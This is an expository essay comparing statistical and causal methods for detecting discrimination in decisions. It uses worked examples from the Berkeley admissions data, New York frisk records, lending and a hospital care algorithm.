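Žliobaitė and colleagues split the gap between two groups into an explainable part and a remainder, which they call bad discrimination. The same three computer scientists published a longer article on the subject two years later, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013). In the 2011 formulas, e is a stratum, such as one university programme, and P(+) is the probability of a favourable decision:

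```
total gap        =  P(+ | men) − P(+ | women)

fair rate in e   =  [ P(+ | e, men) + P(+ | e, women) ] / 2

explainable gap  =  sum over e of
                    [ P(e | men) − P(e | women) ] × fair rate in e

bad gap          =  total gap − explainable gap
```

Their example is an invented university with two programmes:

| Programme | Women applying | Women's rate | Men applying | Men's rate | Fair rate |
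|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 15% | 200 | 25% | 20% |
| Computer science | 200 | 35% | 800 | 45% | 40% |
| Both | 1,000 | 19% | 1,000 | 41% | |

The total gap between men's and women's admission rates is 22 percentage points. If each programme had admitted both men and women at its fair rate, 24% of women and 36% of men would have got in. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are bad discrimination.

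The fair rate is a simple average of the men's and women's rates, rather than each programme's actual admission rate, which is 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Medicine's actual rate is low partly because the programme is biased against women, who are most of its applicants. Using the actual rates would count some of that bias as selectivity, which would raise the explainable part to 15.6 points and lower the bad part to 6.4.

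With the simple average, the bad gap is a weighted mean of the gaps within strata, where each stratum's weight is halfway between its share of the men and its share of the women. For Berkeley's six largest departments, the choice of department explains 17.8 points, more than the whole gap of 14.2, so the bad gap is 3.6 points in women's favour.

Žliobaitė and colleagues also use the fair rates to correct past decisions before training a model on them. Within each programme, they rank applicants by estimated chance of admission and change the decisions closest to the borderline, where bias is most likely to have affected the outcome. In the example, they would admit 40 more women and 10 fewer men to medicine, and 10 more women and 40 fewer men to computer science.

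### Legitimate factors and admissible variables

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, define conditional statistical parity for courts that decide whom to detain before trial:

```
E[ d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X) ]  =  E[ d(X) | ℓ(X) ]
```

X is everything the decision-maker knows about a defendant, d(X) is the probability of detention, g(X) is the defendant's group, and ℓ(X) contains only the legitimate factors. The equation holds if, among defendants with the same legitimate factors, the average probability of detention is the same in every group.

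Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much conditional parity would increase violent crime, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and treating the number of prior convictions as the only legitimate factor. They looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants and satisfying conditional parity. Under that rule, released defendants would commit an estimated 4% more violent crime than under the best rule with no fairness condition. The estimated increase under statistical parity was 9%. Conditional parity generally requires different risk thresholds for black and white defendants with the same number of convictions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues favour a single threshold for everyone.

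Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, give the idea a causal form. Their system asks its user to list the admissible variables, through which the protected attribute may influence the outcome, and treats all others as inadmissible. Let S be the protected attribute, O the outcome and K a set of other variables:

```
P( O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k) )  =  P( O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k) )
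```

The term do() means setting a variable from outside, as in an experiment, instead of observing its value. A procedure is "justifiably fair" if the equation holds for every set K that includes all the admissible variables. Salimi and colleagues prove that a procedure is justifiably fair whenever every causal path from S to O passes through an admissible variable. Users therefore don't have to supply a full causal diagram. The system adds and deletes training records until the outcome no longer depends on the inadmissible variables among people with the same admissible ones. On the Adult data, one version removed almost half of the discrimination and reduced accuracy by 1%.

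The causal definition can disagree with conditional statistical parity. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college that admits applicants only on their qualifications. Half of the women and half of the men are qualified, so 50% of each group is admitted. Yet each department admits men at a higher rate than women, 100% to 80% in one and 44% to 20% in the other, because qualified men and women apply to the two departments in different proportions. Sex and qualifications both influence the choice of department, which makes department a collider. Holding it constant creates a gap even though admissions are unbiased. An analyst with records of qualifications could avoid this error by holding those constant too.

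### A measure for European courts

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity as a minimum standard of statistical evidence when claimants accuse an automated system of discrimination under EU law. For each stratum, it uses two shares:

```
D  =  the group's share of the people rejected
A  =  the group's share of the people accepted

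disparity in stratum i      =  Dᵢ − Aᵢ

conditional disparity       =  sum of nᵢ × (Dᵢ − Aᵢ) / n
```

Here nᵢ is the number of people in stratum i and n is the total. A positive value means the group makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the accepted.

European courts have used statistics inconsistently. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that limited unfair-dismissal claims to people with at least two years in their job. The European Court of Justice said the best approach is to compare the proportions of men and women who can and cannot meet a requirement. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the two-year requirement, and the court considered the difference too small to show indirect discrimination, the rough EU counterpart of disparate impact. In other cases, the court looked only at the people a rule disadvantaged. In *Gerster*, it relied on the fact that 87% of part-time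 workers in the Bavarian civil service were women.

Wachter and colleagues find a test they call "negative dominance" implicit in many of these judgments. To meet it, a group must make up more than half of the disadvantaged and less than half of the advantaged. This works for women, who are about half of the population, but not for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white employees and 10 black ones, and a decision harms all 10 black employees. Under this test, the company can escape suspicion by also harming only 10 white employees. Comparing D with A avoids the problem, because the company would have to harm all 100 white employees.

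They argue that their measure suits courts because judges still decide which factors to hold constant and how large a disparity is acceptable. Unlike a significance test, the measure reports the size of a disparity. A common measure would also help claimants who cannot afford their own statisticians, and might prevent the "battle of numbers" that an Advocate General, an adviser to the court, had warned about.

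### The measure applied to Berkeley

The six largest Berkeley departments show how the calculation works:

| Department | Applicants | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of accepted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 5.7% | 14.8% | −0.091 |
| B | 585 | 3.7% | 4.6% | −0.009 |
| C | 918 | 65.6% | 62.7% | +0.029 |
| D | 792 | 46.7% | 48.7% | −0.020 |
| E | 584 | 68.4% | 63.9% | +0.045 |
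| F | 714 | 47.5% | 52.2% | −0.047 |
| Pooled | 4,526 | 46.1% | 31.7% | +0.144 |

```
( −0.091×933 − 0.009×585 + 0.029×918
  − 0.020×792 + 0.045×584 − 0.047×714 ) / 4,526  ≈  −0.02
```

The pooled disparity of +0.14 counts against the university, while the conditional disparity of −0.02 slightly favours women. Without department A, it is almost exactly zero. Negative dominance would not have flagged even the pooled figures, because women were only 46% of those rejected. (The table in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* gives 313 as the number of men whom department B admitted. The correct figure is 353.)

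SageMaker Clarify, a tool from Amazon's cloud business AWS, calculates the measure. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* gives the size-weighted formula for data, and AWS also documents a version for a model's predictions. The tool closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features.

The open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 has a function with the same name, but it appears to calculate something else. Its documented formula averages over the protected groups, not over strata, and the function has no input for a factor to hold constant. With two groups of equal size, the formula always gives zero, because one group's disparity is the negative of the other's. For Berkeley it gives −0.03, which is close to the true conditional figure only by coincidence, since the formula uses no information about departments.

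### Human and algorithmic recruiters in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) used a ratio version of conditional parity to study recruiting at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or ignore. The search results hide names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers took gender from candidates' own reports or inferred it from first names.

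The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each method, the researchers divided the rate at which it selected women by the rate for men:

| Method of selection | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| The algorithm's top candidates alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| – their choices from the list | 0.791 |
| – their choices from later searches | 0.876 |

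Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the algorithm together produced the fairest selections. However, recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others. A small sign of this is that the ratio among the algorithm's own top candidates was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 overall.

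The ratios in the table also aren't adjusted for any relevant factor. The comparison group was everyone with a CV online, and Kaya and Bogers acknowledge that this makes the conditional measure the same as ordinary statistical parity. A low ratio could simply mean that many vacancies were for electricians.

A further analysis compared candidates within 87 job categories. Women had the higher contact rate in only 13 of them, so the mix of vacancies probably does not explain all of the overall gap. Among the 20 categories most dominated by one sex, the ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. It was 0.59 for electricians, 0.87 for nurses and midwives, and 1.39 for executives. But Kaya and Bogers did not compare the three methods within categories, so it is unclear whether recruiters who used the list were also the fairest when candidates were comparable.

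### Who draws up the list

None of the formulas determines which factors are legitimate. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that decision to the law or to experts in the field, and Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, leave it to the system's users, whose list of legitimate factors expresses social norms and values. But the user of a hiring system may be the employer whose decisions are under suspicion.

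The result can depend on which variables are accepted as legitimate explanations. The Adult dataset includes a variable called "relationship", with values such as "husband" and "wife". Holding it constant accounts for much of the income gap between men and women, but largely because it reveals their sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues doubted that it was a good explanation and left the question to lawyers. In a later chapter, *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013), Kamiran and Žliobaitė gave marital status as an example of a discriminatory factor and education as one that could explain a gap.

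Defenders can reply that somebody always chooses which factors count as legitimate. Comparing raw rates amounts to using an empty list, and others can at least challenge each factor on a written one. Wachter and colleagues want courts to choose because otherwise developers would do so by default, without democratic legitimacy. The reply is a good argument for publishing the list, but not for including any particular factor. Žliobaitė and colleagues' method, for instance, is valid only if past bias affected the decisions directly and not through the explanatory factor.

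### Coarse categories and thin ones

People in the same broad category can still differ in relevant ways. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had too few records to compare groups at each number of prior convictions, so they used four bands: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. Suppose a judge detains everyone with two convictions and releases everyone with one. If 80% of one group's members in the one-or-two band have two convictions and 50% of the other's do, the groups' detention rates within that band will be 80% and 50%, even though the judge considered only convictions.

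Narrower categories reduce this problem but soon contain very few people. Five factors with four levels each produce 1,024 strata, or about three of the Broward County defendants per stratum. Conditional demographic disparity is also undefined in a stratum where everyone receives the same decision, because either the accepted or the rejected group is empty.

Wachter and colleagues warn that anyone who searches every combination of factors will find some in which an unbiased system looks biased by chance. They recommend testing a stratum separately only if there was already good reason to suspect bias there, and otherwise combining the strata. This reduces false alarms, but combining strata can hide real bias.

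### What an average can hide

Salimi and colleagues describe a second imaginary college, where one department admits 80% of men and 20% of women and the other does the reverse. Most applicants of each sex choose the department biased against them, and the overall admission rate is 32% for both. If equal numbers of men and women apply, women's disparity is +0.44 in the first department and −0.44 in the second. The departments are the same size, so the conditional disparity is zero. The bad gap in Žliobaitė and colleagues' formula is also zero.

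This is a fault of averaging. Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates in every stratum, so it correctly identifies both departments as biased. An auditor could instead average the sizes of the disparities and ignore their signs, which would give 0.04 for Berkeley, but chance differences would then add up as well. Reporting the rates in each stratum next to the average is safer.

The average also gives less weight to bias against small groups. If p is a group's share of the applicants in a stratum and a is the stratum's overall acceptance rate, then

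```
D − A  =  p(1 − p) × (other applicants' rate − group's rate) / [ a(1 − a) ]
```

Suppose a stratum accepts half of its applicants, and one group's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points below everyone else's. The disparity is 0.20 if the group makes up half of the applicants but only 0.016 if it makes up 2%. A court that applied one threshold to every case would therefore protect minorities less, the same fault that Wachter and colleagues found in negative dominance. They would answer that courts should set the threshold case by case. To do that well, judges would need the acceptance rates as well as the disparity.

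A decision-maker can select carelessly within one group and still produce equal rates in every stratum. Carey and Wu raise this objection to both kinds of parity. Wachter and colleagues' measure cannot detect such carelessness because they designed it for cases in which nobody knows who was qualified.

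## The case for holding only risk or qualification constant

Supporters of another view hold constant only what the decision is meant to track, such as a borrower's chance of repaying a loan or a pedestrian's chance of carrying a weapon, so they don't need a list of legitimate factors. They argue that a police officer should be equally likely to frisk two people who are equally likely to be armed, however much the two differ in other ways. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued for this approach, and the statisticians Sharad Goel, Sam Corbett-Davies and their colleagues turned it into a method.

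At Berkeley, this would mean comparing men and women who were equally well prepared for graduate study, regardless of which department they applied to. The admission counts do not allow that comparison.

### How a list of factors can mislead

Leaving out a relevant factor causes omitted-variable bias. Suppose loan officers consider applicants' payment histories, which differ on average between racial groups, but the available records omit these histories. An analyst who compares applicants with the same income may find a racial gap even if the officers applied one standard to everyone. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, regard this problem as normal, since analysts can rarely measure everything that matters to a decision.

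Adding more factors reduces this problem but can cause the opposite one if some of the factors are associated with race or sex and have little to do with the purpose of the decision. Ayres named this included-variable bias. His example is an employer that promotes only people with a high-school diploma, as in the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

The same error can occur in an analysis of frisks. Suppose officers record "furtive movements" for 50% of the black people they stop and 25% of the white people. The movements have nothing to do with weapons, and everyone has a 2% chance of carrying one. Officers frisk 80% of the people with this note on their record and 40% of the others:

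```
Black people frisked:   0.50×80 + 0.50×40  =  60%
White people frisked:   0.25×80 + 0.75×40  =  50%
```

An analyst who holds furtive movements constant will find no gap in frisk rates, because officers frisk black and white people with the same note at the same rate. But everyone in the example is equally likely to be armed, so holding risk constant leaves a gap of 10 percentage points.

Many factors are partly relevant and partly a stand-in for race. In segregated cities, a home ZIP code reveals a lot about a person's race, which is a reason to leave it out, but it may also contain information a lender can properly use. Ayres suggested including every factor and capping each one's weight at a justifiable level. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, the latest version of Jung and colleagues' paper, objects that such caps are hard to set and defend in practice.

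### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose a three-step method, called risk-adjusted regression, that counts each factor only to the extent that it predicts the outcome.

The first step is to estimate each person's risk from everything in the records. For frisks, risk means the probability that an officer would find a weapon by frisking the person. A model trained on data from the people whom officers frisked estimates this probability for everyone they stopped. The model may use race and sex, because omitting them can distort the estimates. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model of reoffending that omits sex will overestimate women's risk.

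The second step is to compare how often officers frisk members of each group at the same estimated risk. In the latest version, Jung and colleagues use a linear equation, in which R is the estimated risk:

```
P(frisked)         =  β(group) + γ × R

risk-adjusted gap  =  β(black) − β(white)
```

The analysis holds only R constant, so furtive movements and ZIP codes affect the result only through their contribution to R. The third step is to calculate how much the gap could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

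Risk-adjusted regression addresses the second of three questions in a US disparate-impact case. A court first asks whether a practice burdens one group more than another, then whether a legitimate aim justifies the burden, and finally whether a less harmful alternative would serve that aim. The method does not test for disparate treatment. An officer who openly used race to predict who was armed could pass, because the estimated risk may also depend on race.

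### Frisks in New York

Police in the United States may stop a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime. They may frisk the person, which means patting down the outer clothing, only if they believe the person is armed. Frisks suit the method well because their one purpose is to find weapons, and the records show whether officers found one.

Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk are the share of people frisked divided by the share not frisked, so black people's odds were (57/43) / (44/56), or about 1.7 times white people's. The latest version of the paper reports gaps in percentage points. The odds ratios in this table come from the 2019 version:

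| Held constant | Black people's odds / white people's | Hispanic people's odds / white people's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Every recorded factor | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk, precinct and type of location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Holding risk constant makes the gap larger than in the raw figures. On average, the white people officers stopped had an estimated 2.7% risk of being armed, compared with 1.5% for black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. If officers had decided whom to frisk based on risk, they would have frisked white people more often than the other two groups, but they frisked them less often.

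The gap becomes much smaller when Jung and colleagues hold constant every recorded factor except hair and eye colour, which they left out as obvious stand-ins for race. They attribute this to included-variable bias. Factors such as furtive movements are associated with race but poorly predict whether someone has a weapon.

An earlier study, *Analysis of Racial Disparities in the New York Police Department's Stop, Question, and Frisk Practices*, by the research organisation RAND, held circumstances constant instead of risk. RAND compared stops from 2006 that were similar in time, place and other respects. Officers frisked 29% of white suspects and 33% of nonwhite suspects in similar situations. They frisked 46% of black suspects and 42% of white suspects in similar situations. RAND described both differences as slight. Each corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2, the same as Jung and colleagues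 found with every recorded factor held constant. The studies cover different years, but the match suggests that RAND found a slight gap and Jung and colleagues found a doubling of the odds largely because they held different things constant.

Officers responded only weakly to risk. Even the riskiest people had only about a 10% chance of carrying a weapon, and officers frisked more than 40% of those with the lowest risk. By concentrating on the people most likely to be armed, they could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks, particularly of black and Hispanic people. Jung and colleagues note that US courts have not settled whether disparate-impact law requires a more efficient policy of this kind.

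At every level of risk, officers frisked black and Hispanic people more often than white people, so the direction of the gap does not depend on how an analyst averages over risk levels. The direction of the gap between black and Hispanic people does depend on the averaging, because officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but high-risk black people more often than high-risk Hispanic people. If most Hispanic people were low-risk and most black people high-risk, the majority of each group could correctly say that officers treated them more harshly than equally risky members of the other group. Holding risk constant therefore does not rule out contradictory comparisons, since the direction of a gap can differ between risk levels just as it can between departments.

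Risk may not be the only legitimate consideration, either. Some people argue that frisking low-risk pedestrians in high-crime neighbourhoods deters crime, although others dispute this. Jung and colleagues therefore also held precinct and type of location constant, as the last row of the table shows. They acknowledge that this can reintroduce included-variable bias. When a decision has more than one legitimate aim, supporters of this view again have to decide which other factors to hold constant.

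### A gap without race in the decision

Jung and colleagues also tested their method on simulated stops, for which they knew the true risks. They used the New York records to build one model of who gets frisked and another of who is armed, leaving race out of both, then used the models to generate ten million stops.

The simulated decisions did not use race, but at equal risk, black people had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked that white people had, and Hispanic people had 1.7 times the odds. The simulated officers, like the real ones, gave weight to signs that were more common among black and Hispanic people but were weak predictors of whether someone had a weapon.

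The researchers then took a sample of 100,000 stops and hid the true risks. When they held every recorded factor constant, frisk rates were similar across the three groups. This correctly showed that race had not influenced the decisions, but it missed nearly all of the disparate impact. Risk-adjusted regression recovered the true odds ratios almost exactly. For the latest version, they repeated this with 100 simulated datasets and simpler models, and the estimates were again close to the truth, though sometimes slightly too high or too low.

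The simulation is also relevant to algorithms. An algorithm that does not use race passes any comparison that holds all its inputs constant, but it can still fail a comparison at equal risk if it gives too much weight to inputs that predict risk poorly.

### Risks that the records miss

Officers notice things their forms leave out, such as how a person answers a question. If they tend to frisk people who give suspicious answers, those people will be more likely to be armed than others with the same recorded details. A model trained on the people frisked will then overestimate the risk of those who were not.

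In 2019, Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They let its frequency in each racial group take any value. To check whether this allowance was large enough, they deleted 20 items about the circumstances of the stop, including "fits description" and "furtive movements", from simulated records. The range of estimates still included the true gaps. With the same allowance, black and Hispanic people in the real data were still more likely to be frisked than white people at equal risk.

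The latest version replaces the imagined factor with a single number, ε, which limits the average error in the estimated risks:

```
average of | true risk − estimated risk |   ≤   ε
```

For a given ε, the researchers calculate the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the share of frisked people in each group who were armed. An ε of 0.7 percentage points, a large error when the average risk is only 1.7%, corresponds to a simulated case in which a lot of important information is missing.

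Jung and colleagues also divided New York's 76 police precincts into three sets by the racial mix of the people stopped there, and found similar gaps in each. But in the precincts with the highest share of nonwhite people among those stopped, an average error of 0.7 points could reverse the gap, or hide one about ten times as large. The citywide result is less sensitive to such errors.

This analysis does not cover stops that officers never recorded. According to the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023), frisk rates in recorded stops no longer differed significantly by race after a federal court ordered reforms. But the report's adjustment for undocumented stops suggested that between 2016 and 2019 black people were eight to 14 percentage points more likely to be frisked than white people and others.

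### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of decisions instead of the decisions themselves. If a bank applies the same standard to everyone, he argued, black and white borrowers should repay at the same rate, even if black applicants are on average less creditworthy. If black borrowers repay more often, the bank has apparently lent only to exceptionally safe black applicants. This comparison, called the outcome test, requires neither a list of factors to hold constant nor a model of risk.

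However, the outcome test can suggest discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank whose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying and whose black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance. Its white borrowers repay 95% of the time and its black borrowers 99%, so the outcome test wrongly indicates that the bank holds black applicants to a higher standard.

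This is the problem of infra-marginality. The bank's standard determines the risk of the marginal borrower, the least safe person it will accept, but the repayment rate is an average over all borrowers, most of whom may be well above the standard. Like admission rates at Berkeley, this average depends on how a group is distributed as well as on how the institution treats its members.

The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose a bank requires a 65% chance of repayment from white applicants and 75% from black applicants. Half of the white applicants have a 90% chance and half a 70% chance, and the bank accepts them all. Half of the black applicants have an 80% chance and half a 70% chance, and the bank accepts only the safer half. Both groups of borrowers repay 80% of the time, even though the bank rejects black applicants with a 70% chance of repaying and accepts white applicants with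 the same chance.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) analyzed policing in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality had probably made the outcome test misleading there. The paper introduced a threshold test, which estimates both the distribution of risk in each group and the standard applied to that group. Jung and colleagues object that the test's results depend partly on the model's assumptions and that using it requires considerable statistical expertise. Risk-adjusted regression avoids infra-marginality by comparing people with the same level of risk.

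### Combining decisions and outcomes

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine Becker's test with a comparison of raw decision rates. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. For loans, the combined test works as follows:

```
If      P(loan | group B)          <   P(loan | group A)
and     P(repaid | loan, group B)  >   P(repaid | loan, group A)

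then    the lender holds group B to a higher standard than group A.
```

If only one of the conditions is true, the test is inconclusive. The analyst does not hold any factor constant in either comparison.

The conclusion depends on an assumption called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Among applicants with the same probability of repaying, group B's share must either never fall or never rise as that probability increases. One group is then safer than the other, in that at least as large a share of it is above any given standard, and its members above that standard are on average at least as likely to repay as the other group's.

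The next step in the proof is the case where the lender's standard for group B is no higher than its standard for group A. If B is the safer group, its members receive loans at least as often as A's, so the first condition is false. If B is the riskier group, its borrowers repay no more often than A's, so the second condition is false. Both conditions can therefore be true only if the lender's standard for B is higher.

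The test can fail at Jung and colleagues' imaginary bank. Suppose 40% of its white applicants have a 95% chance of repaying, 30% of its black applicants have a 99% chance, and everyone else has a 50% chance. If the bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance, black applicants get loans less often than white applicants, but those who get them repay more often. Both conditions indicate a higher standard for black applicants, even though the standard is the same for everyone. The assumption is false here because black people are a large share of the applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, none of those with a 95% chance and all of those with a 99% chance.

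Gaebler and Goel expect the assumption to be roughly true when risk is about equally hard to predict in each group. If risk is much harder to predict in one group, they suggest asking whether the decision-maker has ignored useful information about that group to hide discrimination. They checked the assumption on data about online loans, law-school applicants' chances of passing the bar exam, defendants' risk of reoffending, and contraband in police stops. It was approximately true in all four cases, and simulations showed that the test still worked with violations of that size. These checks are approximate, partly because nobody knows whether people who were refused a loan would have repaid it.

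Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California. A search is a burden, so the signs are reversed, and a group faces a lower standard for searches if officers search its members more often but find contraband less often. The pair found widespread discrimination against black and Hispanic people. By discrimination they mean a double standard, intended or not.

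*In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination* (Pandya, 2026) suggests using the test for employment. If an employer hires members of one group less often but those it hires perform better, it is holding that group to a higher standard. Most employers already keep the necessary records. But the test works only if the employer bases its choices on predicted performance and someone later measures that performance.

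### When the recorded outcome is biased

All of these methods can mislead if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what the decision is for. The best-known case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at one large hospital. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

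The algorithm predicted cost about equally accurately for black and white patients. However, black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above a threshold. At that threshold, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If the algorithm had treated equally sick patients alike, the share of patients above the threshold who were black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

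An analyst who used predicted cost as the measure of risk would have found no racial disparity, because the algorithm gave black and white patients with the same predicted cost the same priority. Using illness as the measure reveals a large gap between the two groups in the same decisions. Controlling for predicted cost in effect hides this disparity, so controlling for only one measure of risk does not by itself prevent included-variable bias.

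Corbett-Davies and Goel, who support this view, themselves warn in an abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)* that people must define and measure the target of a prediction carefully to avoid entrenching biases in the data. They add that requiring an algorithm to satisfy a mathematical definition of fairness does not generally solve the problem. The hospital case supports both points. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the algorithm's developer to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Enrolling black and white patients at equal rates would still have selected the most expensive patients within each group, who are not always the sickest.

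Some outcomes are also much less open to bias than others. Whether a frisk produces a weapon depends less on anyone's opinion than a supervisor's rating does. Similarly, a laboratory can measure lead in water. *Estimated Childhood Lead Exposure From Drinking Water in Chicago* used risk-adjusted regression to compare how often blocks with different racial compositions had been screened for lead, given their estimated risk of exposure.

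In Pandya's proposed use in hiring, the effect of the bias depends on its direction. If supervisors underrate employees from the group that the employer hires less often, those employees' recorded success rate falls, and the test may be inconclusive even if the employer holds the group to a higher standard. If supervisors overrate them, the test may indicate a higher standard that doesn't exist.

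Better measurement does not help when people disagree about the purpose of a decision. A university that wants both high achievers and wider access to a profession has to decide how much each aim should count before anyone can compare equally qualified men and women.

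## The case for judging each causal path separately

A person's sex or race can affect a decision through several causal paths, and on this view each path should be judged separately. A Berkeley committee that marked down women's applications would have treated those women unfairly. Whether it was also unfair that women tended to apply to departments with fewer places is a separate question. An analyst should therefore work out how much of a gap each path produces before anyone decides which parts are unfair. The computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and the statistician Drago Plečko, among others, have used Judea Pearl's causal diagrams to build methods for measuring fairness.

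The counts from machismatics and social warfare fitted three different causal diagrams. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that statistical measures of fairness cannot distinguish between such diagrams, even with unlimited data, so the analyst has to supply the diagram.

### The standard fairness model

A full diagram of an admissions process could contain dozens of variables. The standard fairness model is a template that sorts them into four groups:

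```
X   protected attribute, such as sex
Z   confounders, which X does not influence
W   mediators, which X may influence
Y   decision

Direct path:      X → Y
Indirect path:    X → W → Y
Spurious paths:   X ↔ Z → Y     and     X ↔ Z → W → Y
```

The double-headed arrow means that X and Z are correlated although X does not influence Z. Users of the template don't need to know how the mediators, or the confounders, affect one another among themselves, but they have to assume there are no hidden common causes apart from whatever links X to Z.

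As Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) point out in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, the template can fit any set of records. This makes it widely applicable, but it also means an analyst can't tell from the data that a variable is in the wrong group. Location could easily be misclassified. In Zhang and Bareinboim's main example, it is a mediator, because religious people choose to live near places of worship. But *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives ZIP code as an example of a confounder. If a person's race affects where she can find a home, ZIP code is a mediator, and an analyst who treats it as a confounder will report part of the indirect effect as spurious.

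### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim split the raw gap into three parts using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. With men coded as 0 and women as 1, Y(0) is the decision a person would have received as a man, and W(1) is the set of mediators, such as choice of department, that the person would have had as a woman. Y(0, W(1)) is then the decision the person would have received if the committee had treated them as a man but they had applied where they would have applied as a woman.

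```
a  =  P( Y = 1 | X = 0 )             men's actual rate
b  =  P( Y(0) = 1 | X = 1 )          women's rate if they had been men
c  =  P( Y(0, W(1)) = 1 | X = 1 )    women's rate if they had kept their own
                                     mediators but been treated as men
d  =  P( Y = 1 | X = 1 )             women's actual rate

spurious effect  =  b − a
indirect effect  =  c − b
direct effect    =  d − c

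raw gap          =  d − a  =  spurious + indirect + direct
```

Only the confounders change from a to b, only the mediators from b to c, and only the decision-maker's treatment from c to d. Zhang and Bareinboim measure the direct effect in the opposite direction and subtract it, which gives the same total.

The records contain a and d but not b and c. If the standard fairness model is correct, however, an analyst can calculate all three effects from observed rates by summing over every combination of confounders z and mediators w:

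```
spurious  =  Σ  P(y | 0, w, z) × P(w | 0, z) × [ P(z | 1) − P(z | 0) ]

indirect  =  Σ  P(y | 0, w, z) × [ P(w | 1, z) − P(w | 0, z) ] × P(z | 1)

direct    =  Σ  [ P(y | 1, w, z) − P(y | 0, w, z) ] × P(w | 1, z) × P(z | 1)
```

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious effect with a company that hires purely on education, in an imagined society where education makes people less religious. Education therefore confounds the comparison between believers and non-believers. In their simulation, the company hired every non-believer and no believers. The direct and indirect effects were both zero, so the spurious effect accounted for the whole gap. The company has a good defence, because education matters for the job. But if it had selected on something irrelevant to the work, the spurious effect could be as objectionable as an indirect one, so spurious paths should be judged too.

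Raw rates can be equal even when the effects along separate paths are not zero. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the raw gap was less than one percentage point, while the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have equal raw rates is almost never enough to control the effect along each path.

### The six Berkeley departments, path by path

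For Berkeley, we assume that sex influences the choice of department, that both may influence admission, and that there are no confounders or hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, the spurious effect is zero, and c in the formulas is the standardised rate of 30.2% given earlier, which combines the women's mix of departments with the men's admission rates. This makes the indirect effect −14.3 percentage points and the direct effect +0.1.

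An analyst can also make the changes in the other order, starting with the men and changing how committees treat them before changing where they apply. At the women's admission rates, 51.6% of the men would have got in. The results are quite different:

| Order of the changes | Start | Middle | End | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments, then treatment | 44.5% | 30.2% | 30.4% | +0.1 | −14.3 |
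| Treatment, then departments | 44.5% | 51.6% | 30.4% | +7.1 | −21.3 |

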